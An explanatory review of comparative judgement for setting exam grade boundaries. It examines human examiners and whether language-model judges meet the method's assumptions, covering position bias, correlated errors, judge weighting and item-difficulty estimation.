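Expertise matters for some material. Chambers and Cunningham describe a study by Davies and colleagues in which mathematicians and educated non-mathematicians compared written explanations of what a mathematical proof is. The two groups' scores correlated only modestly, and the non-mathematicians' choices didn't produce a reliable scale. Whitehouse and Pollitt also present evidence that judges need to be teaching at the level they are judging, so general knowledge of a subject may not be enough.

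In other cases, people without the usual expertise produce similar results. School students' comparisons, for example, sometimes correlate with those of experts. Critics of the method see this as a problem for the idea that comparisons are valid simply because experts make them. In a reply, researchers at Loughborough University largely agree that the judges' expertise alone would be a weak reason to trust a method, and that its validity has to be tested in each case.

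Thwaites and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment* that, for second-language essays, most of the evidence in favour of judges from outside language testing is agreement with other scores for the same texts. Such agreement isn't enough for a pass standard.

Suppose two groups of judges rank last year's scripts in the same order, and this year's too. One group thinks the new test is 3 marks easier, and the other thinks the tests are equally hard. The correlation between their rankings would be 1 within each year, but their new boundaries would be 3 marks apart. An evaluation of new judges therefore has to compare the boundaries they produce, ideally on tests whose relative difficulty is already known.

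### A different skill

Carrying a standard to a different skill is harder still, because "better" may mean different things on the two tests. An examiner can compare two essays on different novels by asking how well each is argued, but has no similar way to decide whether an essay is better than a set of chemistry answers. The examiner would have to judge how impressive each is for its own subject, which already assumes a common standard for the two.

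Problems can arise even when the tests are more alike than that. The researchers who split the maths exam also ran an experiment with two GCSE chemistry papers that covered different topics. The second paper was 5.4 marks harder out of 60, but five examiners' comparisons implied that it was 1.3 marks easier. The 95% interval, from 0.7 marks harder to 3.3 marks easier, excluded the 5.4-mark difference. Curcin and Lee suggest that this benchmark may be questionable, since marks on papers with different content are hard to equate by any method.

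One examiner in that experiment made the most consistent choices in the group. The examiner preferred the script from the second paper whenever it had at least 4 more marks, and otherwise preferred the script from the first paper, with one exception. This looks like careful marking combined with a fixed belief that the second paper was about 4 marks easier, but that estimate was wrong by more than 9 marks.

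Exam boards have a practical reason to want standards to carry across content, because one comparative judgement exercise per qualification would be much cheaper than one per paper. *Is one comparative judgement exercise for one exam paper sufficient to set qualification-level grade boundaries?* considers a way to use a single exercise without directly comparing different skills. Examiners link the old and new versions of one paper, and the board uses students' marks on that paper to estimate how this year's students compare with last year's. It can then use that estimate to set the boundaries on the other papers.

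This approach works only if the difference between the two years' students on one paper is a good guide to the difference on the others. Suppose this year's students write better essays than last year's but are no better at analysing data. If the board links the essay paper and assumes the same improvement everywhere, it will overestimate how hard the data paper was and set its grade boundary too low.

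## Whether the human findings hold for language-model judges

A language model could take over the examiners' comparisons of old and new scripts if it met the assumptions that the method makes about judges. Each assumption affects the boundary differently when it fails:

| Assumption | Effect on the boundary if it fails |
| --- | --- |
| All answers lie on one scale of quality | The result depends on which answers the judge compares |
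| Judges are about equally discerning | Weak judges dilute the verdicts of good ones |
| Judges make independent errors | Shared mistakes remain, and the interval is too narrow |
| Answer order has little effect | The boundary shifts if one test's answers always come first |
| Judges allow for the difficulty of the task | The boundary moves too little, too far or the wrong way |

### One scale of quality

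If a judge weighs accuracy in one pair and style in the next, its verdicts can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, counted such cycles for eight small open models. One of the datasets was Topical-Chat, which has 60 conversations with six candidate replies each. When the models compared how engaging those replies were, they averaged 0.44 cycles per group of three replies.

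The 0.44 is higher than the 0.25 that coin flips would give, but much of it could reflect position bias rather than the lack of a single scale. With six replies and one winner per pair, at most 8 of the 20 possible groups of three can form a cycle, or 0.40, so the researchers probably counted verdicts before combining the two answer orders. Under their formula, a judge that always picked the first reply would score 2.

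Other results from the same study are more favourable to a single scale. On SummEval, the researchers pooled the eight judges' verdicts and fitted a Bradley–Terry scale for each criterion. The average rank correlation with human scores was 0.494, compared with 0.452 when they averaged each summary's win probabilities instead.

A single scale is therefore a useful approximation for one criterion and one kind of text, but it can fail on more varied material. In the DIAL tests, the ranking that fitted the judges' verdicts on all prompts poorly matched human votes on the non-English prompts.

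### Judges with different discernment

Language models clearly differ in how strongly they respond to a difference in quality, although simplified pairs normally assumes that all judges respond equally strongly. On SummEval, the average correlation with human scores was 0.504 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.157 for Llama 3.2 3B.

Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model from 2026 give each judge its own discrimination parameter, γ:

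P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(qA − qB)))

If A is better by 1, a judge with γ = 2 picks A 88% of the time, one with γ = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time, and one with γ = 0 picks at random. The program estimates the qualities and the γ values together, without human labels. Judges whose verdicts follow the common scale closely get a high γ and more influence over the result.

Qian and colleagues call their version BT-σ, where σ is 1/γ. They fit it to the judges' probabilities after averaging them over both answer orders. Compared with a model that treats all judges alike, BT-σ raised the average correlation with human scores from 0.494 to 0.505 on SummEval and from 0.585 to 0.598 on Topical-Chat. It did better on six of the eight criteria.

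These gains are small, and on SummEval the weighted panel of eight did no better than Gemma 2 9B alone. However, BT-σ is meant for evaluators who have no human labels, and they wouldn't know that Gemma was the best judge.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) present the other version in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*. They fit it to plain verdicts, counting a tie as half a win for each side. With ten judges ranking 20 models from Chatbot Arena, the weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.9955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.9699 for the unweighted one.

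Both rankings are very close to the human one. The weighted ranking differs from it by the equivalent of about three swaps of neighbouring models. Weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues call a correction. But GPT-4 led Claude-v1 by 0.003, and each score had a margin of error of about 0.21.

Weighting narrowed the average interval by 5.4%, which the researchers take as a gain in precision. This comparison is misleading because the two models use different units. The weighted scores span 1.31 units from best to worst and the unweighted ones span 1.93. Relative to these spans, the weighted intervals are about 40% wider.

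The weighted model's wider intervals may reflect the uncertainty more accurately. In simulations with unequal judges, the ordinary model's 95% intervals contained the true score less than 95% of the time, and the shortfall grew with the number of comparisons. The weighted model's intervals still contained the true score close to 95% of the time.

### What the weights can't detect

Like the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, these extensions can't supply a cut score. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons determine the quality scores only up to a shift and a change of scale, since doubling every score while halving every γ changes no probability. Reversing the sign of every score and every γ would also fit equally well, so Xu and colleagues fix the direction of the scale by assuming that γ is positive.

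Shared bias is a bigger practical problem. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and every judge treats the extra length as worth 0.8 units of quality. The model will estimate a quality gap of 0.8 and won't reduce any judge's weight. If one judge instead ignores length, its verdicts will fit the common scale worse, so the model will give less weight to the only unbiased judge.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that better agreement doesn't show that shared biases are gone. On SummEval, their reliability estimates correlated at 0.90 with how rarely each judge produced cycles, but at only 0.72 with how well it agreed with people. There were only eight judges, so both figures are rough, but they suggest that the weights measure consistency more directly than accuracy. A small set of human comparisons would help find judges that are consistently wrong.

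### Repeated calls and panels of examiners

Calling one model a hundred times is very different from asking a hundred examiners. Suppose each judge has a fixed belief about how much harder the new test is, and that belief is typically off by 3 marks. Random variation in 300 comparisons adds an error of about 1.3 marks, as in the earlier simplified pairs example. The table shows the typical error in the new boundary.

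| Who makes the comparisons | 300 comparisons | 30,000 comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six examiners with unrelated beliefs | 1.8 marks | 1.2 marks |
| Six models whose beliefs have a correlation of 0.5 | 2.6 marks | 2.3 marks |
| One model | 3.3 marks | 3.0 marks |

With 300 comparisons, the error for the six examiners is √(3²/6 + 1.3²), or 1.8 marks, because their mistaken beliefs partly cancel. For one model, it is √(3² + 1.3²), or 3.3 marks. More calls remove nearly all the random variation, but they don't remove the model's mistaken belief about difficulty, which is the same in every call.

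Repeated calls can also make the same mistake on a given pair. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a formula that included the correlation between errors predicted the accuracy of repeated-call panels to within 2 percentage points. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 or 9 points.

The table idealises examiners by assuming that they don't share beliefs about difficulty. In Ofqual's maths exercises, two separate groups of examiners made much the same errors. If real panels do share such beliefs, their error would be larger than 1.8 marks. The advantage of people over models depends on how much less people's beliefs overlap than models' do.

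### How many judges a panel is worth

A standard formula converts a panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied it to preference pairs from RewardBench. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

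| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

As the panel grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between judges' errors. At a correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6 independent judges. Using models from different developers helped little in Kohli's panel, where each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. Changing the prompt wording or temperature made almost no difference, and asking for reasoning raised the correlation to 0.46.

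A larger effective number of judges doesn't guarantee better verdicts. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the majority vote of the three strongest judges was 93.3% accurate. A panel that added three Gemini models and five small open models had an effective number of 3.8 judges, but its accuracy was 91.5%.

Wrong reference labels may explain some of the high correlation among the strongest judges. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge makes independent errors on 4% of pairs. Each judge will appear about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46, because they usually disagree with the same wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels hardly changed the correlation for the small models. That result may not hold for strong judges, which make so few errors of their own that a few wrong labels can matter a lot.

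Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison favours people, however, because the human majority defined the correct answer. If most people made the same mistake about a sentence, the study would count their answer as correct. A fairer comparison would use a task whose correct answers don't depend on human votes.

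Even with these doubts, treating every model's verdict as separate evidence is a mistake. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs and had ten judges vote on each pair. In one category, counting all 1,000 votes as independent produced a statistically significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when counting each pair once. If ten such judges compared the same 300 pairs of scripts, treating their 3,000 verdicts as independent would make the boundary's standard error about 1.7 times too small.

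### Order effects in people

Few studies of human comparative judgement seem to have measured order effects, so it isn't clear how people compare with models. The effect may be small in examiners because they can look back and forth between two scripts, but this still needs to be measured.

Exam boards could measure position bias with little extra work if their software records which script appeared on the left. With random placement, 300 comparisons would be enough to estimate the share of wins for the left-hand script to within about 6 percentage points. Showing some pairs to examiners in both orders would also reveal decisions that change with the order but cancel out in the overall share.

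The order effects on news summaries and near-identical stories are large enough to reject the assumption as a general rule for language models. Kohli also found that, on RewardBench, all nine judges kept some preference for the answer labelled A, even though the prompt warned against it.

### Judging how hard a question is

A judge applying an existing standard to a new test has to know how much harder or easier the new questions are. Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues (2026) tested part of this ability in *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts*. They chose 60 questions from each of six areas of primary school maths and estimated the questions' difficulty from Dutch pupils' answers. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3 235B then judged the questions' difficulty without seeing those answers.

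In one format, the model estimated the share of pupils who would answer a question correctly. In the other, it picked the harder of two questions, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry scale to its choices. The table shows the average rank correlation with the pupils' results.

| What the researchers used | Single questions | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's answer | 0.486 | 0.730 |
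| Token probabilities | 0.625 | 0.732 |
| Token probabilities and two worked examples | 0.672 | 0.723 |

Comparisons did much better in the first row, but they also used far more calls, with 1,770 comparisons per area against 60 single estimates. The single estimates had only one decimal place, so many questions must have tied. Using the token probabilities to break those ties reduced the gap from 0.244 to 0.107, and adding two questions of known difficulty to the prompt reduced it to 0.051. Much of the advantage of comparisons in this study therefore came from the coarseness of the single estimates.

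The models did best on simple arithmetic and worst on word problems, where the average correlation across all formats was 0.50. The word problems were in Dutch, which may have contributed to the weaker result. For comparison, Kolesnikova and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the correlation between human experts' estimates and the true difficulty ranged from zero to about 0.9.

A good rank correlation isn't enough to set a boundary. Suppose two tests each have 50 one-mark questions, and a judge correctly says that every new question is harder than every old one. If pupils answer 70% of the old questions and 60% of the new ones correctly, the average score drops by 5 marks. If they answer 69% of the new ones correctly, it drops by only half a mark. The judge's ranking is perfect in both cases, but the boundary should move ten times as far in the first.

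Kolesnikova and colleagues suggest adding questions of known difficulty to the comparisons and measuring the size of the errors. That would test the information needed to set a grade boundary, but not whether a model uses its knowledge of difficulty when it compares two students' work. An examiner can know that a paper is hard and still favour a script with more right answers.

### New benchmarks and new versions

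A judge that passes a test on one kind of material may do badly on another. In Norman and colleagues' full table, the largest change in rank between benchmarks is Llama 3.3 70B's fall of 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, though they also give the largest change as 14. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between two of the three benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all of them.

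Most of this movement involves MT-Bench. The published ranks on JudgeBench and RewardBench correlate at 0.89, while the ranks on MT-Bench correlate at about 0.50 with either. The judges' scores on MT-Bench are also close together, with only 0.03 of kappa between fifth and fifteenth place. The results show that a good rank on a benchmark that barely separates judges is weak evidence of how well a judge will grade harder material, but they don't show that a judge's ability is unpredictable on every new task.

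If the judge's verdicts follow the marks less closely on the new task, any order preference will also move the pass boundary further.

Replacing a judge with a newer version creates similar problems. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring Qwen 3 sizes and MiniMax releases on four datasets. None of the MiniMax updates gave a reliable improvement, and among the Qwen models only the step from 1.7B to 4B did, on two of the datasets.

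Two versions of a judge can have similar accuracy but be wrong about different answers, so they are not necessarily interchangeable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a Mistral 3.2 judge whose scoring collapsed while its written reasons remained intact, a failure that comparing accuracy would not reveal. An evaluator who changes the judge should run both versions on the same linking answers and compare the boundaries they produce.

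### Language models beside teachers

Schools already use language models for comparative judgement. No More Marking, a company that sells the service, reports in its post *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* that models agree with human judges about 80% of the time, while humans agree with each other about 85% of the time. It recommends having models make 90% of the comparisons.

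The gap between 80% and 85% agreement understates the difference in accuracy, because human errors lower both figures. Suppose all pairs are equally hard and judges make independent errors. Two people who each pick the better text 92% of the time will agree on about 85% of pairs. A model that agrees with such a person 80% of the time picks the better text about 86% of the time, so it is wrong on about 14% of pairs, compared with 8% for the person. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide.

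In *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, No More Marking attributes every large disagreement so far between human judges and the model to human error, mostly a reaction to handwriting. This is plausible, since clearer handwriting may also have helped scripts in the physical education experiment. But the post doesn't explain who decided which side was wrong, and the company has an interest in the answer. The company does acknowledge some smaller disagreements in which it thinks the model was wrong.

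Under the recommended split, people see each text twice, so a class of 30 gets 30 human comparisons, since each one involves two texts. An agreement rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, too wide to reveal a modest fall in the model's performance. Pooling results across many schools would give a much better check, though it could hide problems with a particular kind of writing.

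No More Marking also links its assessments so that schools can compare writing scores over time. Once models make most of the comparisons, their errors could affect those links. The agreement rates can't show whether this happens, because two judges can agree about most pairs and still make different allowances for a harder task.

### A direct test of carrying a cut score

Kolesnikova and colleagues, No More Marking's overview, and the studies of panels and judge weights report no experiment in which a language model carried a cut score over to a new test and researchers checked the result against a known answer. Their results cover parts of this task, such as ranking questions by difficulty or choosing the better of two answers.

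Tests of language-model judges could start with the maths exam that researchers split into two halves, because the true difference in difficulty and the examiners' estimate of it are both known. A language model could compare transcribed scripts from the two halves, seeing every pair in both orders. If its comparisons implied almost no difference in difficulty, it would probably be counting right answers and ignoring how hard the questions were.

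Model calls are cheap enough to repeat this with many different splits of the exam, including some with equally hard halves and some whose halves differ in difficulty by 10 marks. Plotting the estimated differences against the true ones would show what share of the difference the model allows for. If it consistently allowed for two thirds, an evaluator could correct the error on similar tests, but if the share changed with the topic or the size of the difference, the evaluator would need new linking evidence for each test.
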